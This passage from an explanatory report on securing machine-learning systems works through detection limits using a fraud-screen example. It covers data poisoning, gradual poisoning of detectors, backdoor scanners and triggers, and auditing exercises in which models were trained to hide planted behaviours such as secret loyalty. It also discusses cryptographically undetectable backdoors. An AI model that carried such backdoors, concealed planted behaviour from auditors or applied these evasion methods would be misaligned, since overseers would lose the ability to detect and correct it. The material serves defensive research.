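A health check is a small request that a monitoring program sends to a server every few seconds. If several replies in a row are late or missing, the program sends that server's traffic to a spare, which is called failover. This works when a broken part stops, slows down or returns an error. A health check would detect attacker A's flood against the payment screen within about a minute, but the spare might not help because failover would send the flood there too.

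While attacker B gets 20 chosen frauds a day past the screen, every health check succeeds. The screen still returns a correctly formatted verdict in its usual 40 milliseconds. Some health checks also send a test case with a known answer, such as an old fraudulent payment that the screen should hold, but this would reveal B's attack only if the test payment resembled B's payments.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

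Engineers who build systems out of many computers distinguish crash faults, in which a computer stops, from Byzantine faults, in which it can do anything, including return wrong answers that look valid. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

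The usual protection against both is to run several copies of a program, called replicas. The number required depends on the kind of fault and on how the replicas communicate:

| Kind of fault | Conditions | Replicas needed to tolerate *f* faults | For one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Others can tell that a replica has stopped, and all working replicas process the same requests in the same order | *f* + 1 | 2 |
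| Crash | Replicas must agree on the order themselves and can't tell a stopped replica from a slow one | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Byzantine | All working replicas process the same requests in the same order | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Byzantine | Replicas must agree on the order themselves, and messages can be late or lost | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |

The first and third rows come from Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*. If replicas can only crash, any answer that arrives is correct, so one working replica is enough. If they can also give wrong answers, the correct answers must form a majority.

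*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) covers the case in the last row. *f* of the *n* replicas may never reply, so the system has to proceed after *n* − *f* replies. But the silent replicas may only be slow, in which case up to *f* of the replies received could be wrong. The correct replies outnumber the wrong ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

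Lamport and colleagues found the same number in a different setting, where every message arrives but a traitor can tell different generals different things. But if generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

All these counts set a limit on how many replicas fail at once, and that limit is reasonable only if one failure doesn't cause the others. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend that each replica run different software and have a different administrator and password.

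### Why copies of a poisoned model agree

Suppose the payment company runs its screen on four servers and takes a vote. If B breaks into one server, the other three outvote it. But if B has poisoned the training data, all four servers load the same poisoned model and vote to pass B's payments.

The vote can't help because it compares the replicas' outputs with each other rather than with the correct answer, and replicas that start in the same state and process the same requests produce the same output. Schneider calls a component faulty when its behaviour no longer matches its specification. If the specification is "run this model", none of the four servers is faulty.

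Language models make the comparison harder because the same model can word its answer differently each time. Four copies of a poisoned chatbot might give four differently worded answers that all recommend the same company.

Separately trained models would do better. Suppose the company trains three models on different data, each of which catches 90% of fraud, and holds any payment that at least two of them flag. If B has poisoned one of them, a payment from B is held only if the other two both flag it. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 81% of B's payments, and about four of the 20 would get through. If they always made the same mistakes, two would get through. But if all three models learned from the same poisoned records, all 20 could get through.

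Studies of forecasting suggest that language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Using models from different suppliers doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one possible reason.

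Those correlations may exaggerate how much the models depend on each other. As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out, two unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Also, the forecasting studies measured ordinary errors, so they can't show how often one attack would affect several suppliers' models.

### The most that accuracy can fall

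Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a group makes up a share *b* of all cases, then

> overall accuracy = (1 − *b*) × accuracy elsewhere + *b* × accuracy inside the group

If an attack changes outputs only inside the group, the first term stays the same, and

> fall in overall accuracy = *b* × fall in accuracy inside the group ≤ *b*

This limit is often called a dilution bound, because the unaffected cases dilute the effect on overall accuracy. B's 20 payments are 0.02% of the daily total, so B can't lower accuracy by more than 0.02 percentage points. Accuracy actually falls by 0.018 points, because the screen would have missed two of the payments anyway. Even if B got all 1,000 daily frauds through, accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points.

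*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested an attack of this kind on a model that identifies vehicles at road junctions by their sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. The attacker relabelled some trucks in the training data as cars.

| Truck labels changed | Overall accuracy | Trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | About 0% |
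| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

With 48 changed labels, the model classified nearly every truck as a car, yet its overall accuracy was still 87.6%. Dilution explains only part of why accuracy fell so little. If the original model had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, more than it actually fell.

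Dahme writes that a loss of this size is smaller than the normal variation between training runs, but doesn't report that variation. The accuracies for 0, 48 and 96 changed labels are within 0.2 points of each other, so a fall of 2.6 points would probably have been noticeable.

The most likely explanation is that the original model already misclassified most trucks. The first row suggests that it didn't classify them as cars, so it may have classified them as buses or trams. In that case, the attack mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. The last row also supports this explanation. It lists 192 changed labels, but the training data contained only about 182 trucks, so the attacker presumably changed them all. The resulting model, trained without any recordings labelled "truck", was still only 1.2 points less accurate than the original. If its accuracy on other vehicles was unchanged,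 the original model had recognised fewer than half of the trucks.

Another possibility is that the poisoned model got better at recognising other vehicles by about as much as it got worse at trucks. The paper doesn't report the original model's accuracy on each class, which would settle the question. The attack made the model label trucks as cars, but the original model may already have been poor at recognising trucks.

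Dahme also calls attacks on rare classes "provably invisible" to anyone monitoring overall accuracy. The bound proves only that the fall in accuracy is small, and whether monitoring can detect it depends on how much accuracy varies by chance. On the payment screen, daily accuracy varies by chance by about 0.03 points, so a fall of 2.6 points would be obvious on the first day.

### How long attacker B stays hidden

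We can work out how long B's attack would take to detect by comparing its effect with the noise in the same way. The figures below come from the invented numbers in the payment example, assuming that errors on different payments are independent, that the company knows its normal error rates exactly, and that it promptly learns the true label of every payment.

The screen normally makes 1,090 errors a day. The standard deviation of that number is

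> √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 99,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 32.7

B adds 18 errors a day, or 0.55 standard deviations. Over *n* days, the extra errors grow in proportion to *n* but the noise grows only in proportion to √*n*, so the attack gradually becomes easier to see:

> size of the effect after *n* days = 18√*n* ÷ daily standard deviation

The table shows when the effect reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm. The slice in the last row is a merchant category with 40 frauds a day, including all 20 of B's.

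| What the company counts | Ordinary day | Under attack | Daily standard deviation | Effect after one day, in standard deviations | Days to reach three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors (accuracy) | 1,090 | 1,108 | 32.7 | 0.55 | 30 |
| Missed frauds (recall) | 100 | 118 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Missed frauds in the slice | 4 | 22 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 1 |

The attack is the same in every row. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of its noise comes from honest payments, which B doesn't affect. In the first row, an alarm set at three standard deviations would have roughly an even chance of going off on day 30. B could lengthen all these delays by passing fewer payments a day.

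Real errors are also less orderly than this. Fraud often comes in waves, and staff occasionally adjust the screen's threshold. An adjustment that raised recall by two percentage points would completely hide B's attack, and collecting more data would not help.

### Late and missing labels

A company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the cardholder complains. The problem extends beyond payments. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe true labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

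If every label arrives 30 days late, the company detects B's attack after 31 days using the slice, 33 using overall recall and 60 using accuracy. By then, B has gained 558, 594 or 1,080 extra payments. Measuring the slice instead of overall recall now saves only two days out of 33, so faster labels would help the company more than a finer breakdown.

Missing labels cause further delay. If customers report only half of the frauds that get through, the company sees 9 extra frauds a day instead of 18, and the drop in recall takes six days instead of three to reach three standard deviations. B could make this worse by choosing victims who seldom check their statements.

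### A thousand slices

The merchant category works so well because it contains all of B's payments. The company doesn't know in advance which slice to watch, so it might monitor 1,000 of them, defined by country, merchant, time of day and so on. If each slice contains 40 of the day's 1,000 frauds, the slices have to overlap, and each fraud belongs to about 40 slices.

If the noise is normally distributed, each slice has a 0.135% chance per day of exceeding three standard deviations without any attack, so a thousand slices produce an average of 1.35 false alarms a day. The true average is higher, about five a day by exact calculation, because the number of missed frauds in slices this small is a small whole number with a lopsided distribution. The false alarms would tend to come in clusters because the slices overlap.

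Staff who investigate several false alarms every day may stop taking alarms seriously. A higher threshold solves much of this problem. If the company raises an alarm only when a slice has at least 14 missed frauds in a day, it gets about one false alarm every eight weeks across all 1,000 slices. B's 20 payments would still trigger an alarm on the first day.

But slicing recall helps little when the attack is spread across the slices. Suppose the company instead divides its frauds among 25 regions, with 40 frauds in each, and B's payments are scattered evenly over them. Each region then has less than one extra missed fraud a day, and the effect takes about 62 days to reach three standard deviations in any one region, compared with three days for recall over all frauds.

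### Drift detectors that watch inputs

When labels arrive late, a company can still look for drift in the data. A typical detector compares recent inputs with older ones, for example by checking whether the average payment has grown or more customers are using new accounts. Rao and colleagues list drift among the things practitioners find hard to monitor, although their evidence is workshop comments and excerpts from papers, not tests of detectors.

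Some attacks leave the inputs unchanged, so input monitoring can't detect them, however good its statistics are. If B poisons the screen and then submits the same 20 payments that other fraudsters would have submitted anyway, the attack changes only the screen's verdicts, which the detector doesn't measure.

Evasion changes the inputs, but 20 disguised payments among 100,000 have almost no effect on daily averages, so a drift detector is more likely to respond to a holiday weekend than to B.

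The company could watch the verdicts instead, which also requires no labels. The screen normally holds 1,890 payments a day, and 1,872 under attack. But if fraudsters attempted 980 frauds one day instead of 1,000, the number of held payments would also fall by about 18. The company can't tell which happened from the number of held payments alone, however many days it waits.

Drift detectors are still useful against cruder attacks. If somebody corrupted the screen so that it held half of all honest payments, the number of held payments would rise immediately.

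### Retraining on the attacker's data

A company that detects drift often responds by retraining the model on recent data, which can teach the model to accept an attack as normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) showed how this works on an internet backbone in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a small number of patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It learned four patterns from the traffic on all of the network's links and raised an alarm if the residual, the part of the traffic those patterns didn't account for, was large.

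The attacker in the experiment wanted to flood one route without setting off the alarm. In the week before, they added widely varying amounts of junk traffic to that route from a single compromised site. PCA derives its normal patterns from the largest variations in traffic, so the retrained detector counted the route's erratic behaviour as normal. Most of the flood then fit those patterns, and the residual stayed small.

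An attacker can make a flood detector miss floods by adding extra traffic to the data it learns from. In a test on measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites, the detector normally missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. A slower attack worked better. After increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, with the detector learning from each poisoned week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading it.

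A drift monitor that compared each week with the one before would measure only a 5% increase. One that compared each week with the first would measure about 16% after three increases, which is easier to notice, but a growing network could produce the same figure. Allowing the detector to learn more than four patterns did not stop the attack. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) went on to develop a defence for this type of detector.

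Gradual poisoning doesn't always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes attacks on an autoencoder, the type of detector that Kravchik and colleagues attacked. Beyond a certain attack size, the poisoning always set off an alert, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample the operator used for checking. Kravchik and colleagues had more success, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the detector's design and settings.

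The payment screen could learn from B's attack even if B never tampered with its training data. Suppose B gets 20 disguised frauds a day through and nobody reports them. The company records them as honest payments, so after three days it has 60 wrongly labelled examples, as many as B added in the earlier poisoning example. After the next retraining, the screen might pass similar payments without any disguise.

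Retraining can also reset the alarms. If the company uses the weeks before each retraining as its new baseline, it will accept B's 88.2% recall as normal. An alarm triggered by changes will then have nothing to detect unless B becomes greedier.

### How many answers an audit needs

Payments have true labels, even if they arrive late, but when a chatbot recommends an accounting program, there may be no correct answer to compare with. An auditor can still ask many similar questions and count how often the chatbot recommends each company. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, since poisoned language models have often scored about as well as clean ones.

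Suppose a chatbot recommended a certain company in 5% of its answers before an update and recommends it in 6% afterwards. To detect this with a conventional statistical test, the auditor needs about

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,150

answers from each version, or 16,300 in total. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the increase were only half a percentage point, each version would have to supply about 31,000 answers, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. A jump from 5% to 50%, on the other hand, would show up in a few dozen.

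If a chatbot answers a million such questions a day, an increase of one percentage point means 10,000 more recommendations of the company each day. An auditor who didn't know which company to count and checked 100 at once would need about 19,400 answers from each version to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. These sample sizes assume that the answers are independent, so asking one question 8,150 times would reveal little about the chatbot's answers to other questions.

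Even a significant increase wouldn't prove an attack. The company might have released a better product, or the new version of the chatbot might have learned from more recent reviews.

Random sampling is still less effective against a backdoor. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that a sample of 10,000 random prompts includes it at least once is

> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

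The auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the bad answer, and would also have to recognise it. Some triggers are much more common, such as the code formatting that Tran and colleagues used. Others may never occur in ordinary prompts.

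## Methods for finding a hidden bias

A defender who suspects that someone is steering a system can compare it with a reference, such as a record of its parts, a set of known answers or another model. Each comparison can reveal a bias only if the bias makes the system differ from the reference.

### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record lists what went into a model, where each part came from and who handled it. A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since its owner signed it. The owner computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient computes the hash again and checks it against the signature.

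If the payment company's supplier signs the screen's weights, the company will notice if someone swaps them on a server. Checking the signature takes seconds and almost never gives a false alarm, although both sides have to protect their keys and software. But the signature will still be valid if attacker B poisoned the training data before the supplier signed the model.

Provenance records can help find poisoned data. If each payment record lists its source, the company may find that all 60 of B's false records came through one account. Provenance records are less useful for text from the public web, where a developer may know a page's address but not who wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining provenance records with filters, but consider both underdeveloped.

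### Filtering what a model learns or reads

Filtering out unusual or suspicious training examples requires a pass over the data and loses some honest ones.

Filters work well against conspicuous poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on an older attack that inserts an odd word into its examples, and both caught every poisoned example. Less conspicuous examples are harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most filter settings caught none, and the best missed more than half. That attack was meant to extract private data, but an attacker trying to steer a model's outputs would have to get examples past the same kinds of filters.

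Draganov and colleagues also showed that filtering can fail even when the defender knows exactly how an attack works. They trained models on text that seemed harmless but carried a preference for a chosen person, country or religion. The main filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean data. None of the 11 defences they tried reliably stopped the attack.

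Some defences did weaken the attack. When another model rewrote every answer in the training data, the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 mini fell by more than half for three of four targets but rose for the fourth. Success also depended on the poisoned share of the data, and the main experiments poisoned every example in their datasets. An attacker who controls 1% of a dataset would probably achieve much less.

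Defenders can also filter what a trained model reads. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines documents that plant false notes in an assistant's memory. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise these attacks. With as few as 125 training examples, its AUROC exceeded 0.95, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random harmless case more than 95% of the time.

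That score could still mean many false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents. If one document in 1,000 contains an attack, it will raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

### Secret test cases

A company can write test cases with known answers and hide them from everyone who supplies its data or models, because a supplier who had seen the cases could train a model to pass them. If the supplier also runs the model, the supplier sees the questions in each test, so the company needs new ones from time to time.

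The choice of cases matters more than their number. B's 20 payments are 2% of the daily fraud, so a random set of 150 past frauds has about a 95% chance of including at least one like them. But even a clean screen would miss about 15 of the 150, so a few more misses would be weak evidence of poisoning. A set of 30 frauds of B's type would be much more informative, because a clean screen would miss about three and the poisoned one might miss all 30. However, the company has to think of testing that type and pay staff to label the cases.

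Secret test cases, like an ordinary test set, are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless they contain the trigger. In the small language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a stealthy backdoor leaves accuracy on questions without the trigger unchanged at about 88%.

### Paired prompts

An auditor can ask a chatbot the same question twice, changing only the name of a product, person or group. Suppose the auditor describes an accounting program and asks whether a bakery should buy it, first under one company's name and then under a rival's. The description is the same, so the answer shouldn't depend on the name. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the bakery should buy the program for this test to work.

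Pairs with matching answers say nothing about which company the chatbot favours. If it recommends only the first company's program in *b* pairs and only the second's in *c* pairs, the auditor can calculate

> (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

To test for a bias, subtract the number of pairs favouring one company from the number favouring the other, and divide by the square root of the two numbers' sum. Without a bias, the result is roughly a standard normal variable. If 60 pairs favour one company and 30 favour the other, the result is 3.2, which would rarely happen by chance. A bias could still have an innocent cause, such as one company's better reputation in the training data.

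For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned language models to test detection methods. Some were trained to write negatively about one famous person. The most successful version for each of six base models gave negative answers about him 55% to 100% of the time. An auditor could find a bias that strong with a few dozen pairs, but only by trying his name. Smaller biases may take thousands of answers to detect, and a bias that needs a trigger won't appear without it.

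### Comparison with another model

A company can run the same cases through a new model and an earlier version, then have staff examine the cases where the outputs differ. This finds poisoning that happened between the two versions, and it costs little if the company has kept the earlier one. Comparing the new model with an independently trained one can also reveal older poisoning, but it costs far more and fails if both models learned from the same bad data.

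For a planted web page or a saved note, the useful comparison is still between the same model's answers with and without it.

Hughes and colleagues compared poisoned models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The two groups' average scores on four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%. However, scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. The team suggests that defenders could use such shifts as a warning sign. But a defender usually lacks a matching clean model and would have to work out how much ordinary fine-tuning shifts the scores.

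An attacker can also train a model to resist this comparison. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs while changing their behaviour when a trigger appeared. The trigger still worked about 68% of the time when the planted behaviour was a negative tone, not counting one base model that the training damaged badly. It worked only about 9% of the time when the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, compared with 39% when models were not trained to stay close to the original.

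### Training on separate partitions

A company can limit how much influence each training record has instead of looking for poisoned records. It splits the records into separate groups, trains one model on each group and combines the models' outputs by vote. Levine and Feizi proposed such a defence in 2021, and the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists their work among defences that act during training.

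The rule that assigns a record to a group must depend only on that record. Adding one poisoned record then affects only one model. If that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. An attacker who adds *r* records therefore can't change the result if

> 2*r* < votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up

Suppose 101 models vote on a payment, and 80 vote to hold it. The gap is 59 votes, so an attacker could not have changed the verdict by adding 29 records, whichever records they chose. This certifies that the verdict is the same as it would have been without the poisoned records, but not that it is correct.

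The guarantee is weakest for rare cases. To certify a verdict against B's 60 records, the company would need at least 121 models that all gave the same verdict. If the 40 genuine frauds of B's type were spread randomly over 121 groups, about 87 of the models would be trained on none of them.

The numbers are worse for language models. Certifying an answer against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would take more than 500 models that all agree. Training them need not take much more compute than training one model of the same size on all the data, because each is trained on only a small part of it. But each would probably be much weaker, and all of them would have to process every question.

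### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scanner searches a finished model for a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no training data. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often recites pieces of its training data.
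2. It collects phrases that recur in the recited text.
3. It looks for phrases that make the model's output less varied and unlike its normal output, and that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

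The scanner's detection rate on 12 poisoned Llama models was 83%. Bullwinkel and colleagues give rates of 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, and 42% for ICLScan, which needs to know that output in advance. A rate of 77% matches 10 of 13 models but no whole number out of 12, so the comparison may not have used exactly the same models.

These results provide little evidence about subtle steering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner can search for triggers without knowing the attacker's goal, but its last step needs a way to score changes in the answers. The researchers used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a slight preference for one company's products would probably require its own score.

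Other tests of scanners have also used fixed phrases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes models whose triggers and target outputs were both random sentences. When the trigger is a topic, memorised text may be less useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to it.

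Hughes and colleagues searched for hidden triggers by adding about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to around 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had put it on the list themselves, and a real defender's list might not include it. Each search also requires about 3.6 million model answers, and trying every pair of tokens would multiply that by 24,000. Three other methods, which built triggers step by step, found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

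Someone who knows a model's bad behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe methods that start from a known harmful action and search for the situation that triggers it. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic tests.

### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask an investigator to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 language models and an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and additional training had made it less likely to disclose the behaviour.

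The investigator chatted with each model and could use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any was right. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's answers | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | Control over the prompt format | 58.0% |
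| A helper model gets the model to write users' messages | Control over the prompt format | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes openings that the model's answers must start with | Control over the start of answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | The model's answers | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | The model's internals | 22.3% |

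Access to a model's internals didn't always improve results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes used a tool too little or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise.

Success also depended on which behaviour was planted. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The training method also made a large difference. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations. A real attacker could choose the training method that is harder to audit.

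Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because a company that received ten accusations would still have to find out which, if any, was true. The success rate also doesn't show how often the investigator would accuse a model with no hidden bias.

Draganov and colleagues also got false alarms when they asked models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of models with an ordinary planted preference, but also 30% of those of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

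### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once a company has found a wrong answer, it can look for the training data responsible. The most direct test is to remove some of the data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. If all the poison came from one of 64 suppliers, the company could remove the data from half of the remaining suspects each time and identify the source after six rounds. Retraining this many times is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

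Poison from several suppliers complicates the search. Suppose B sends 30 false records through each of two suppliers, and the data also contains 40 records of genuine fraud from elsewhere. Removing either supplier's records leaves 30 false records against 40 genuine ones, so the screen holds B's payments again and both suppliers come under suspicion. But if B sends 50 through each, removing either supplier's records leaves 50 against 40, so the screen keeps passing the payments and neither supplier appears responsible.

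Text that a language model has memorised can help an investigator find a hidden bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that 12 small poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. An investigator could search the training data for those passages, provided the attacker hasn't deleted them. The hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer would be harder to trace, because thousands of harmless-looking examples may each contribute a little.

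### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect, even with much better tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a dishonest supplier to train a loan classifier. The supplier can later get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

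"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper proves two main results under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first way to hide a bias works on any classifier, but only if the tester can't look inside. The supplier adds a mechanism that changes the classifier's output when the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret key used to create these signatures, nobody can feasibly find even one input for which the altered and original classifiers give different outputs.

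The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and training data, but it covers only certain kinds of models. One kind, called random Fourier features, turns each input *x* into many numbers of the form

> cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *c*))

where *g* is a random vector and *c* a random number. The classifier adds these numbers up with learned weights, and the sign of the total determines the verdict. A dishonest supplier picks vectors *g* that look random but for which *g*·*v* is always close to a whole number plus one half, for some secret vector *v*. Adding *v* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and so reverses the verdict.

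The supplier uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so filtering the training data would find nothing. Telling the tampered vectors from ordinary random ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. A better test might still find one, and Collins and colleagues didn't reproduce the part of the argument that links the backdoor to a hard problem. But their work suggests that an attacker wouldn't need specialised cryptographic software.

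Some backdoors can be detected despite these results, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner shows. The second result covers models much simpler than today's chatbots, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far it extends to other training methods. But a clean scan can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

### Protection without detection

A company can avoid this problem by training the model itself, or by providing the random numbers for the training and requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The second method suits a supplier that only provides computing power, but it is much harder to use when the company also depends on the supplier to design the training.

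The company could also train a delivered model further to try to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. It is an open question whether the second kind can also survive it.

The company can also add random noise to each input before classifying it, which may drown out the attacker's small change. This works only if the company knows roughly how large that change can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger change, and enough noise to stop it might make the classifier useless for honest customers.

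Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of poisoned language models. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of the text, cut the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, removing 90% of a model's parts raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, and the knowledge score fell to chance.

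The table matches the detection methods and partition voting to five ways of steering a system. The entries are judgements based on the results above and how each method works.

| Method | Evasion | Retrieved content | Stored memory | Targeted poisoning | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and signing | No | Can show which pages an answer used | Can show where a note came from | Can link bad records to a source | Finds weights changed after signing |
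| Filtering | Sometimes, if applied to inputs | Sometimes | Promising in experiments | Conspicuous poison | Conspicuous poison |
| Secret test cases | If they include the disguise | If the search returns the planted page | If run with the affected memory | If they cover the target | If they contain the trigger |
| Paired prompts | Rarely | If they include the favoured name | If run with the affected memory | If they include the favoured name | If they contain the trigger |
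| Comparison | Sometimes, with an independent model | With and without the page | With and without the note | If the other model is clean | Rarely without the trigger |
| Partition voting | No | No | No | Up to a certified number of records | Up to a certified number of records |
| Backdoor scanning | No | No | No | No | Mainly fixed triggers and outputs |
| AI investigator | No | Untested in AuditBench | Untested in AuditBench | Some broad preferences | Rarely without the trigger |
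| Tracing | No | After a wrong answer | After a wrong answer | After a wrong answer, if retraining is affordable | After a triggered answer, if retraining is affordable |

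## Threat modelling and incident response for each goal

The goal of an attack affects what a company should look for in advance and what it has to repair afterwards. The payment screen needs one threat model for an outage and another for wrong verdicts that an attacker chooses. The calculations below use the payment example's invented figures, with extra assumptions stated where they are used.

### Which resource can run out

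To plan for denial of service, the company needs to know which resource an attacker could exhaust and how long users can wait. A flood of 50 requests a second lengthens the wait for a verdict by about a second every second, so if customers give up after ten seconds, the screen becomes useless to them about ten seconds into the flood. A program that checks invoices overnight could tolerate hours of delay.

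Staff time can run out too. Reviewers examine 1,890 held payments on an ordinary day. An attacker who submitted another 1,890 payments unusual enough for the screen to hold would double the reviewers' workload but increase the server's by only 2%. Honest customers with held payments would wait longer, although the server's response times would look normal.

The resource may also be money. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes attackers who overload an AI service to raise its owner's costs. If the payment company automatically rents more servers when traffic rises, the same flood makes it pay for three servers instead of one. Customers notice nothing, so a threat model that covers only outages would omit this attack.

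### Who gains from a different answer

When modelling steering attacks, the company should start with the people who would profit from a changed verdict. They include fraudsters, merchants who want a competitor's payments held, and employees whom either group could bribe.

The threat model should then identify which outputs release money or trigger other actions. When the payment screen passes a payment, the money leaves without review, but a member of staff checks any payment it holds. An attacker therefore gains more from a wrong "pass" than from a wrong "hold", which the reviewer may correct.

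The next question is who supplies the data. The screen's labels come from customers' complaints, merchants' records and staff decisions, any of which could be dishonest. Developers who train on web data have many more suppliers. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, warns about datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses have expired, and whoever buys them controls what later users of the list download. Buying enough of them to poison a dataset effectively can cost as little as $60.

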